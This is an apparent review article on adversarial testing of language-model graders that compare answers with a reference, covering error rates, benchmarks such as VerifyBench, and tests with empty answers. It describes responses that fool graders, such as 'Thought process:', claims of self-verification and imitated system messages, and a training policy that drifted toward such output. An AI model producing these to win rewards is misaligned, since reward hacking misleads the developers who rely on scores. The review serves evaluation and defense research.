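# Adversarial testing of model-based graders that compare answers with a reference

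## What a reference-based grader does and how it can be wrong

A reference-based grader is a program or model that decides whether an answer matches the reference, which is the answer the test's makers consider correct. Developers of language models depend on these graders because a single evaluation can produce tens of thousands of answers, and a training run produces far more, which is too many for people to read. The grader is often a language model itself, and some of its mistakes follow patterns that a tester can find and reproduce. Adversarial testing is the search for these patterns. Testers write or generate wrong answers, give them to the grader, and count how many it passes.

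The grader receives a question q, a reference answer a* and a candidate answer o written by the model under test, and it returns yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a function, J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}. Suppose the question is how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 09:40 and arrives at 12:40 the same day. The reference answer is "3 hours", and the grader has to decide whether the candidate answer means the same thing.

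Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain that a judge without a reference must decide whether a candidate belongs to the set of all correct answers, while a grader with a reference only has to decide whether the candidate is equivalent to one known member of that set, given the question. The grader's task is narrower and usually easier, but matching suits questions with essentially one right answer. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking the candidate directly is simple, and comparing it with one reference graph is both harder and irrelevant, since many different graphs would be correct.

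### From string comparison to language models

The oldest method is to compare strings. It works when only one string is right, but it fails on the train question if a model writes "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two durations as an example of equivalent answers that hand-written rules fail to match, along with 0.5π and 90°, which are equal in a geometry problem.

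Rule-based graders add more rules to try to close the gap. They strip formatting, convert fractions to decimals, or parse both answers as algebra and test whether they are equal. An answer that such a grader accepts is nearly always correct, but the grader can still reject a correct answer written in a form that no rule covers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, where GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer that becomes the reference when its numerator and denominator are multiplied by √6. The benchmark's rule-based evaluator, which measures how many edits separate two expressions, gave it zero.

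For years benchmark makers avoided the problem by using multiple choice, where grading only requires matching a letter. Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple choice measures something other than the ability to answer the question. They trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark with ten options per question, without showing it the questions. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Free-form answers remove that shortcut, but a grader has to read them.

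The grader is now often a language model, and there are two types. A generative grader writes text, often including reasoning, and gives its verdict in that text. Any general chat model with suitable instructions can serve as one. A discriminative grader is a model trained to output only the verdict. Huang and colleagues think the difference matters for security because a cleverly worded candidate answer can steer the text a generative grader writes before its verdict, and a discriminative grader writes no such text.

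Many pipelines combine rules and models. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid, a model checks only the answers that the rules reject. *StudyBench* (2026), a physics and astronomy benchmark, also uses a language model as a fallback. This arrangement recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it doesn't stop the model from accepting wrong ones, because the rules reject nearly all wrong answers and the model then checks them.

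### What graders are for, and what their instructions contain

One use is scoring benchmarks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, with six attempts each, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers yes or no. The published accuracies were calculated by counting those verdicts.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model being trained, called the policy, produces several answers to each question. The grader checks each answer against the reference, giving a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, point out that a common algorithm of this kind amplifies whatever the grader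 accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. The policy can therefore learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts, whereas on a benchmark the same mistakes would distort the score.

A generative grader gets its rules from a prompt, and most grading prompts share the same core rules. Zhao and colleagues gave their general-purpose graders a typical prompt. It tells the model to compare only the final answer with the reference, ignore differences in formatting, and require all the correct options and no others when several apply. The model must reply with only YES or NO, and must answer NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Kelly and colleagues add rules that "ten" matches 10 and that a duration matches the same duration in other units, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes.

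Some prompts also try to keep the grader from doing more than grading. The prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, tells the grader to treat the reference as authoritative and not to solve the problem itself or repair the candidate answer. It also tells the grader to treat the candidate answer as data and never as instructions, to defend against answers that contain orders to the grader.

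Grader prompts differ on what counts as a match. The prompt in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) accepts answers that agree after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 passes for 32/11. The MathArena prompt accepts an approximation only if the question or the reference allows one, so 2.909 would normally fail. The *CoSineVerifier* prompt also ignores units, so it accepts "16" where the other answer is "16km". If a grader accepts an answer with a missing unit, a tester who counts that as a mistake may have found only that the grader followed a different rule.

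### The two errors, and what they do to a score

A grader that returns yes or no can be wrong in two ways.

| | Grader returns yes | Grader returns no |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is right** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Candidate is wrong** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate (FA) is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. The false rejection rate (FR) is the share of right answers that it fails. Much of the literature calls these the false positive and false negative rates, or reports specificity (1 − FA) and sensitivity, also called recall (1 − FR).

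Precision, another common figure, is the share of accepted answers that are right, so it depends on how good the answers were to begin with. If 90% of the candidate answers are right, a grader that accepts all of them and half of the wrong ones still has a precision of about 95%. High precision on a strong model's answers is therefore weak evidence of how the grader treats wrong ones.

False rejections are also easier to notice than false acceptances. A developer whose model loses points has a reason to reread the rejected answers, but nobody has quite the same reason to reread the accepted ones. Kelly and colleagues had a second language model check the answers their grader had failed, and it flagged about 3% as possibly right. This suggests that few of the rejections were wrong, but the audit couldn't detect false acceptances because it included no accepted answers. The expert audit in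 *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* was similarly limited for four of its benchmarks. To save the experts' time, it covered only questions on which every attempt by one model had failed.

Given both rates, the effect on a benchmark score is simple arithmetic. Let the true score be the share of a model's answers that are right. Of those, the grader passes a share 1 − FR. Of the rest it passes a share FA. Adding the two groups and rearranging gives

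observed score = FA + (1 − FA − FR) × true score.

With both error rates at 5%, the grader reports a true score of 30% as 32% and a true score of 90% as 86%. It overstates low scores because there are many wrong answers to accept by mistake, and understates high scores because there are many right answers to reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error changes direction at a true score of FA / (FA + FR), where FA is the false-acceptance rate and FR is the false-rejection rate. This is 50% when the two rates are equal. The measured gap between models also shrinks, in this example from 60 points to 54.

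If the grader's error rates were the same for every model, the rankings would stay the same, because every true score would go through the same formula. Rankings can change when the rates differ between models. Suppose a second model also has a true score of 30%, but the grader accepts 15% of its wrong answers because of their style. Its measured score would be 39%, seven points higher than that of the first model, even though the two are equally good.

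*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which such differences reversed a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It marked wrong about a quarter of Gemma's right answers and about 1% of Qwen's. This judge saw each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and had no reference answer, which made its task harder than matching. The size of its errors therefore does not carry over to reference-based graders, but unequal error rates can reverse a comparison there too.

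Inverting the formula gives the true score as (observed score − FA) / (1 − FA − FR). Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with both rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. The correction is only as accurate as those rates. Applying the 5% rates measured on the first model to the second model's observed 39% gives about 38%, far from its true score of 30%.

### Adversarial inputs

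The formula treats FA as a fixed average over the wrong answers a model happens to give. An adversarial tester looks for the specific wrong answers that the grader accepts. An adversarial input here is a candidate that the tester chooses because they expect this grader to misjudge it, and whose correct label they know by other means.

Whether an input is adversarial depends on the grader. For example, "180 minutes" is adversarial for a string matcher but trivial for most language models. The label has to come from somewhere other than the grader, or the test could never reveal the grader's mistakes. It can come from the way the tester built the candidate, from a calculation, or from human annotators. Because the tester picked adversarial inputs for their difficulty, the share that a grader passes should not be used as FA in the formula. That share does indicate how badly the grader could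 do if a policy began to produce similar answers, as has happened in training runs.

The train question gives one example of each main kind. The reference answer is "3 hours".

| Candidate | Kind | Correct verdict | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "180 minutes" | paraphrase | yes | arithmetic; certain |
| "2 hours 50 minutes" | near miss | no | exact clock times; certain here |
| "3 hours. No, wait: 4 hours." | right answer, then a contradiction | no | a rule about which answer counts |
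| "A few hours." | vague answer | probably no | a convention about how specific an answer must be |
| "Thought process:" | content-free answer | no | the absence of any answer; certain |

The near miss is certain only because clock times must match exactly. When the reference is an estimate, someone has to decide how close an answer must be. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a grading prompt for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, and its examples accept 115k and reject 113k. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, replaces that general rule with an accepted range in each numerical reference answer, so the people who write the reference answers set the tolerance instead of leaving it to the grader.

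The prompts all reject a candidate that gives the correct answer and then contradicts it, though for different reasons. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) treats a response that gives an answer and then negates it as invalid. The SimpleQA prompt allows hedging only if the response contains the full reference and no contradiction, and the MathArena prompt counts the final guess, not an answer considered along the way. These two rules can disagree when the correct answer comes last, as in "4 hours. No, wait: 3 hours." MathArena's rule passes this candidate because the final guess is right, while a strict reading of the SimpleQA rule fails it because it contains a false statement. A tester who wants an unambiguous label should avoid this candidate or state the rule in advance.

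"A few hours" is the hardest answer to label because it is true of the journey but does not give the reference answer. It would fail under Zhao and colleagues' instruction to reject ambiguous solutions, whereas "around three hours, I think" contains the full reference and would pass under the SimpleQA prompt. Human annotators begin to disagree about answers somewhere between these two, and a yes from the grader is then no longer clear evidence of a mistake.

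There is no such doubt about "Thought process:", which is wrong whatever the question and the reference. A bare colon is also wrong unless the right answer is a punctuation mark. A tester can therefore pair either one with thousands of questions without needing an annotator, but neither looks much like the wrong answers models usually give. When Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the failures on their benchmark, 40% were classed as off by one or having a single wrong element; when a second model did the sorting, the share was 32%. Testing a grader on near misses like these requires someone who knows the exact right answer.

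## Graders checked against human-labelled answers

Testers can find near misses by collecting answers that models have given. People label each answer right or wrong, and the testers count how often the grader accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. They can then estimate both error rates for answers like those in the sample.

Before language models did the grading, this method mostly exposed false rejections, where a grader marks a correct answer wrong. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, studied SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. At the time, researchers scored SQuAD answers by exact match or by token F1, which measures how many words two answers share. Bulian and colleagues gathered answers from several systems, dropped those that matched a reference exactly, and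 paired the rest with the references. Human raters saw the question, the passage and both answers, and judged whether the candidate would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. An answer that improved on the reference therefore counted as a match. The raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, and exact match would have failed all of them.

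Counting shared words did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", although it is wrong, while "Napoleon" scores 0 against "Napoleon's". Bulian and colleagues found many equivalent answers at every level of overlap above zero, so no cut-off would have worked. They then trained BERT, an early language model, on the human ratings, and its predictions matched the ratings more closely than word overlap did.

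### Rule-based graders on mathematical answers

Three years later, Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on the rule-based graders common in RLVR. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o, rather than people, label them. Two human annotators judged 1,000 examples, and GPT-4o agreed with them closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

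On answers written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, all three graders had a precision of about 99% or higher, but their recall, the share of right answers they passed, was lower. The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, matches the average for the simplest grader, a string matcher from the VERL training library. The other two graders can parse mathematical notation and passed 92% and 93% of the right answers.

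Recall fell as the answering model got stronger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only the stronger models solve. Recall was also much lower outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a training set that includes physics and finance, the three graders passed between 35% and 58% of the right answers.

To see what a language model adds, Huang and colleagues gave several of them only the answers that Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based grader, had failed. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for grading, recovered 86% of the right answers among these, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. Untrained models of similar size did worse on both counts. The effect on the combined system was clearest on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four training sets for the rules:

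| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 87.7% | 98.8% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Math-Verify, then Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 92.2% | 94.9% |

With the untrained Qwen model as the fallback, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 5.1%. The model's precision, the share of answers it accepted that were right, was 94% when it graded every answer from Skywork-OR1 but 57% when it graded only the answers that Math-Verify had failed, as it does in a hybrid system.

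### VerifyBench and its Hard subset

Test sets with human labels for every item followed in 2025. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two annotators labelled each answer, and another annotator settled any disagreements. The finished set has 1,000 questions, divided equally among those with numeric, expression, multiple-choice and text answers. Each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, so a grader that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

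Math-Verify scored 67%. It did well on numbers (86%) but little better than chance on text (52%), which its rules were not written to handle. GPT-4o scored 93.2% overall and 78% on equations, its worst category. The best grader, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9%. Small models were much weaker, with Llama 3.2 3B at 61%. Yan and colleagues looked at the answers that graders most often misjudged and found many false rejections. Graders rejected correct lists whose values were in a different order from the reference, and correct but unsimplified algebraic answers.

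Removing the reference answer from the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 94% to 76% and most other models' scores by 5 to 18 points.

To build the Hard subset, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million answers with 18 open models, had five language models grade them, and looked for answers on which the five split three to two. People labelled 2,000 of these, and 1,000 remained after Yan and colleagues removed unsuitable items. On this subset, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 72.6%, gpt-oss-20b's from 94.8% to 84.3%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 95.9% to 87.9%.

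Part of that fall is hard to interpret because the two sets have different proportions of right answers. In the Hard subset 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o beat that by less than two points. Math-Verify scored higher on the Hard subset than on the ordinary set (76% against 67%), probably because it rejects so many answers and the Hard subset has more wrong ones.

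Yan and colleagues attribute the surplus of wrong answers to larger models' tendency to accept them, and the scores support this. Llama 3.3 70B made 453 mistakes on the Hard subset. Only 291 answers were right, so even if it rejected all of them, it also accepted at least 162 wrong answers, or 23% of the wrong answers in the subset. But Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five models used to select the items, and these were items on which the five split three to two, so two or three of them were wrong on each. Their low scores therefore partly reflect the selection. GPT-4o and the gpt-oss models were not used in the selection.

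Yan and colleagues also tested whether a grader's score predicts how well it works in training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with five graders as the source of reward. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, which both score above 90% on VerifyBench, produced clear gains on mathematics benchmarks. Graders with low scores helped less, and some could leave the model worse than before training.

### VerifierBench and the newest scores

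Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built VerifierBench, the test set in *CompassVerifier*, from more than 1.3 million answers by over 50 models. They had three Qwen2.5 models grade the answers and discarded every answer on which the three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest under several prompts. People labelled the answers still in dispute, and most of the valuable cases went into the test set, which has 2,817 items. It leaves out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. About 7% of the items are truncated, endlessly repetitive or otherwise invalid responses, which count as wrong in the main results.

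This set was difficult for general models. When asked for a verdict without any reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 76% and GPT-4.1 81%. CompassVerifier-32B scored highest, at 91%. It is the largest of the graders that Liu and colleagues trained, partly on answers from the same collection. But on VerifyBench it scores slightly below GPT-4o, and on the Hard subset it ties with gpt-oss-120b. Some of its advantage on VerifierBench probably comes from learning the conventions of the people who built that benchmark.

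*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini on VerifyBench, its Hard subset, VerifierBench and the science set SCI-VerifyBench. With each set's official prompt, the model averaged 91.0%. The paper's own system adds coded rules that run before the model. GPT-5.5 searched 5,000 separate examples for recurring grading mistakes and wrote rules to prevent them, and the system kept only rules that caused no new errors on those examples. When a rule applies, it decides the verdict, and otherwise GPT-5.4-Mini does. This raised the average to 93.05%, with the rules deciding about a third of the items.

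The table gives accuracy in percent on the three sets that the papers share.

| Grader | VerifyBench | Hard subset | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 50.6 | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 | 76.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

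Exact matching is a useful baseline here because it accepts almost none of these answers, which puts its score close to that of a grader that rejects everything. On the Hard subset, GPT-4o scored little better than this baseline, while GPT-5.4-Mini did much better.

These scores may have little room to improve. Zhao, Shi and Shi examined 80 of the items on which their system still disagreed with the labels. They attributed 53 to labelling problems or ambiguity and 27 to the grader. If those 80 are typical, a higher score on these sets would mostly mean closer agreement with debatable labels.

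### Answers that are mathematical objects

Rule-based graders look safest when answers are short, as most are in the sets Huang and colleagues used. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, needed to grade matrices, intervals, piecewise functions and other long expressions. To choose a grader, they sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 on which they agreed became Principia VerifyBench.

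The human labels matched o3 on 94% of the items and Math-Verify on 6%. These figures add up to 100% because the graders disagreed on every item and one of them was always right. They show that o3 is more reliable when the two graders conflict, but they aren't error rates for ordinary answers.

Math-Verify's precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. Such errors may be rare, since Aggarwal and colleagues looked for conflicts. Still, 99% precision on short mathematical answers does not guarantee the same precision on complicated ones. A hybrid system would accept these 88 answers without consulting its language model.

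Among the graders not used in the selection, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the labels most often, at 95%. It passed 2 of the 93 wrong answers and failed 6 of the 75 right ones. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, agreed 92% of the time, more often than CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained for grading and has eight times as many parameters.

### Whether graders err by accepting or rejecting

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so of two graders with similar scores, one may mostly accept wrong answers and the other mostly reject right ones. The clearest example comes from a different test set that is also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them, averaging about 4,500 tokens per answer, and human experts labelled 45% of the answers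 as correct. In one experiment, the graders read each full response and had eight tokens to give a verdict.

Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall for this experiment. The false acceptance rate follows from

accuracy = 0.45 × (1 − FR) + 0.55 × (1 − FA).

Solving for FA gives the last column below. xVerify-9B-C is a discriminative grader trained for the task, and the Qwen models are general chat models.

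| Grader | Accuracy | Right answers failed (FR) | Wrong answers passed (FA), approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C | 91.0% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.1% | 8% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.3% | 16% | 13% |

The three Qwen models have almost the same accuracy, but the smallest, the 7B model, passes about a quarter of the wrong answers. The largest passes about half as many, but it also fails more right answers. The 7B model would be the riskier source of reward in training, even though its accuracy is less than two points lower.

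Error rates also vary by subject. xVerify-9B-C marked 46% of correct mathematics answers wrong but only 6% of correct chemistry answers, so an average over both subjects would not describe either well.

Changing only the prompt can shift the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on the Hard subset and got about 63% accuracy with Yan and colleagues' prompt and 78.5% with their own. They also report F1, which here combines precision and recall on the right answers. Together with the accuracy figures and the subset's mix of 291 right and 709 wrong answers, the F1 scores imply that their prompt cut false acceptances from roughly 36% of wrong answers to 14%, while false rejections stayed near 40% of right answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy changed less, by about three points.

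Training a model to grade does not reliably make it strict or lenient. On Principia VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-3B failed 26 of the 75 right answers and passed only 5 of the 93 wrong ones. General-verifier was more lenient, with a recall of 93% and a precision of 83%. Any description of model-based graders as "too lenient" or "too strict" therefore needs to include the model, the prompt and the type of question.

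### Answers that never enter the sample

These error rates apply only to the answers that the testers collected. Li and colleagues' figures, for example, come from answers written by QwQ-32B, and the same grader may do better or worse on another model's mistakes. A low count also leaves some uncertainty, even for similar answers. gpt-oss-120b accepted 2 of 93 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 8% for its false acceptance rate.

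Selecting answers by disagreement also removes a more worrying group, the wrong answers that every grader accepts. If all three of Liu and colleagues' first graders accepted a wrong answer, it was removed before a person could see it. The same happened to wrong answers that all five graders accepted for Yan and colleagues' Hard subset, or that both o3 and Math-Verify accepted for Principia VerifyBench. These sets are therefore good for telling graders apart but poor at finding mistakes that graders share. Yan and colleagues' ordinary set avoids this problem because people labelled answers that its first grader had accepted as well as those it had rejected.

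A sample of existing answers cannot include the new ones that a policy will produce during training. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that VerifyBench is limited in this way and does not test whether a policy could exploit a grader. A high score shows that a grader can judge answers from models that were not trained on its rewards. A policy that is trained on them can still drift towards wrong answers unlike any in the test set.

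Aggarwal and colleagues found that a grader can agree with most human labels and still lower a model's performance when used in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 249,000 problems whose answers are mathematical objects, using a different grader in each run. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across their reasoning benchmarks. Its average rose to 31.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the grader and to 16.3% with Math-Verify. It fell to 9.5% with general-verifier, which had agreed with the human labels on 83% of Principia VerifyBench.

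## Controlled tests with answers that contain no answer

Testers don't need human labels for content-free answers, such as a colon or "Thought process:". They pair one fixed response with every question in a set, and the share of yes verdicts is that response's false acceptance rate.

The response has to be wrong for every question in the set, so "Yes" would be a poor choice if some questions had yes-or-no answers. The tester also needs to check the grader separately on correct answers, because a grader that rejected everything would get a perfect result on this test.

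### Gibberish in school tests, and "Sure" in a trivia quiz

In *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) gave nonsense answers to two programs that score short answers in school tests. The programs were trained on scored student answers and did not compare an answer with a reference. The researchers generated 25,000 fake answers in 25 ways, including random letters, random words, and correct answers with the words shuffled. They counted a fake answer as accepted if it earned any points.

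On average, a classifier built on short sequences of letters and words rejected 77% of the fakes, and a neural network rejected 53%, though the network was better at scoring real answers. Each program accepted more than 90% of the random-letter strings on its weakest question. For the classifier, Ding and colleagues traced this to letter pairs that are common in correct answers to that question, such as "ns", which appears in words like "constant", and "kg", the unit. Adding shuffled answers to the classifier's training data made it reject most of the fakes but slightly reduced its accuracy on real answers.

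Some language models pass answers with nothing in them when used as graders. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had chat models grade answers to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. They then replaced the answers with "Yes", "Sure" or a copy of the question. As a control, they submitted a reference answer word for word. The graders mostly rejected the copied question but were less reliable on "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B accepted many of these dummy answers, although its verdicts on real answers agreed fairly well with human ones. Some graders also marked the verbatim reference answer as incorrect.

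### Ten empty responses and twelve graders

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind after a policy in one of their training runs stopped answering questions and wrote little more than "Thought process:". They tested ten responses. Four are a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that might open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

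They paired each response with 18,252 questions from five sets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH contains harder secondary-school problems, and AIME contains problems from a US mathematics competition. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning also cover other subjects. This gives about 180,000 verdicts per grader, so sampling error is negligible. The averages below give each question set equal weight.

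| Grader | Average accepted | Highest rate for one response on one set | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
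| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | "Respuesta", NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | colon, NaturalReasoning |

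Omni-Judge, general-verifier, Multi-sub RM and the two Master-RMs were trained for grading. Zhao and colleagues built the Master-RMs to resist this kind of response. The other seven graders are general models.

A low average acceptance rate can hide a much higher rate for a particular response or dataset. General-verifier accepted about 10% of the responses overall, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. A tester who had tried only "Solution" would have called the grader safe. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the responses on Multi-subject RLVR and 28.2% on AIME.

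These failures did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% and Llama 3 70B scored 92.5%. Few of the wrong answers in such a set look like a blank space, so a grader can accept most blank spaces with almost no loss of accuracy.

For the same reason, the high accuracy of newer models doesn't establish how they would do on this test. The general models in the table date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Gupta and Joshi, who searched for studies published up to September 2026, still give these 2025 figures as the rates for symbols and solution openers. The rates for the flagship models of late 2026 are an open question, but the test would be easy to run on them because it needs no annotators.

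### Thirteen patterns and a grader that resists them

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of responses on 471 mathematics problems. They defined 13 patterns, wrote several responses for most of them, and picked one at random for each problem. Some patterns have no meaningful content, such as single symbols or strings of 1,000 random characters. Others try to influence the verdict without giving an answer. A response might assert that it is correct ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct"), claim to have checked the answer, imitate a system message, or state the verdict the tester wants.

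| Grader | Average over 13 patterns | Worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.8% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| General-verifier | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 77.9% comes from responses that claimed to have checked or explained the answer. The Qwen2.5-Math models were much easier to fool than the general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The two xVerify models, the only discriminative graders in the study, accepted almost none of the responses.

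Huang and colleagues credit xVerify's resistance partly to its lack of any reasoning to steer and partly to its training, which concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones. The results for the ten empty responses suggest that the lack of reasoning is not a full explanation. In that test, the general models had to reply with one word, so Llama 3 70B also wrote no reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted 81%. The training looks more important, because Multi-sub RM, which also learned to give only a verdict, accepted 1.1%. But xVerify is a single family of models, and its resistance could come as much from its particular training data as from its output format.

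Training a grader that writes out its reasoning did not have the same effect. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a small reasoning model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuning made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted the 13 patterns 18.8% of the time on average, compared with 12.3% for the original model. In their accuracy tests, the prompts for trained graders included the question and those for untrained graders did not. If the pattern test used the same prompts, some of the increase in acceptance may come from that difference.

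### Why the two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B

Qwen2.5-72B was one of the worst graders in the first of these tests and one of the best in the second. Its results differed widely even on nearly identical inputs. On MATH, it accepted a lone punctuation mark or blank space between 70% and 87% of the time. On Huang and colleagues' math problems, it accepted single symbols 0.4% of the time, or about 2 times in 471.

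The prompts were different. Huang and colleagues give their prompt for the accuracy tests but do not restate it for the patterns, so the comparison assumes that they used the same prompt for both.

| | Test with ten responses | Test with 13 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the prompt | yes | no, for untrained models |
| Label on the candidate answer | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
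| Rule for bad answers | reject if unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | reject if nonsensical, for example a random string |
| Output | YES or NO, with no explanation | 1 or 0 in a box, with room for reasoning first |
| Qwen2.5-72B on single symbols | 70–87% accepted (MATH) | 0.4% accepted |

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the most important difference is whether the prompt includes the question. When they removed the question and changed almost nothing else, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%, most of the way to the other study's result. Room for reasoning can't explain the gap, because the same model accepted 81.0% on MATH when it could both reason and see the question. The explicit warning about nonsense may explain some of the remaining difference, but neither study tested it separately. The first prompt already included a more general warning,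 and the model still accepted colons.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of empty answers with one prompt but far fewer with another. Changing the prompt can even reverse the ranking of models. The 72B model was about five times as easy to fool as the 7B model in the first test, but about a third as easy in the second. Anyone relying on a grader should test it with the exact prompt that their benchmark or training run uses, and test it again when the prompt changes.

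The steps before grading also affect which responses reach the grader. Some pipelines extract the final answer from a marked place, such as a box, and could fail any response without one. A bare "Thought process:" would then be rejected before it reached the grader, but a colon inside a box would still get through.

### Does the grader solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question itself, and compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the candidate answer. Since the reference is correct, a grader that does this will output "yes" whenever its own solution is correct, regardless of the candidate answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this behavior explains why large models accept so many empty responses.

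Thakur and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar explanation for "Yes" and "Sure". When a candidate has nothing to do with the question, the grader may mistakenly judge the reference answer instead. This explanation requires only that the reference look like a good answer to the question, not that the grader solve anything.

Both explanations depend on the grader seeing the question, so removing the question tests both. The table gives average acceptance over the ten responses.

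| Question set | 72B with question | 72B without | 7B with question | 7B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
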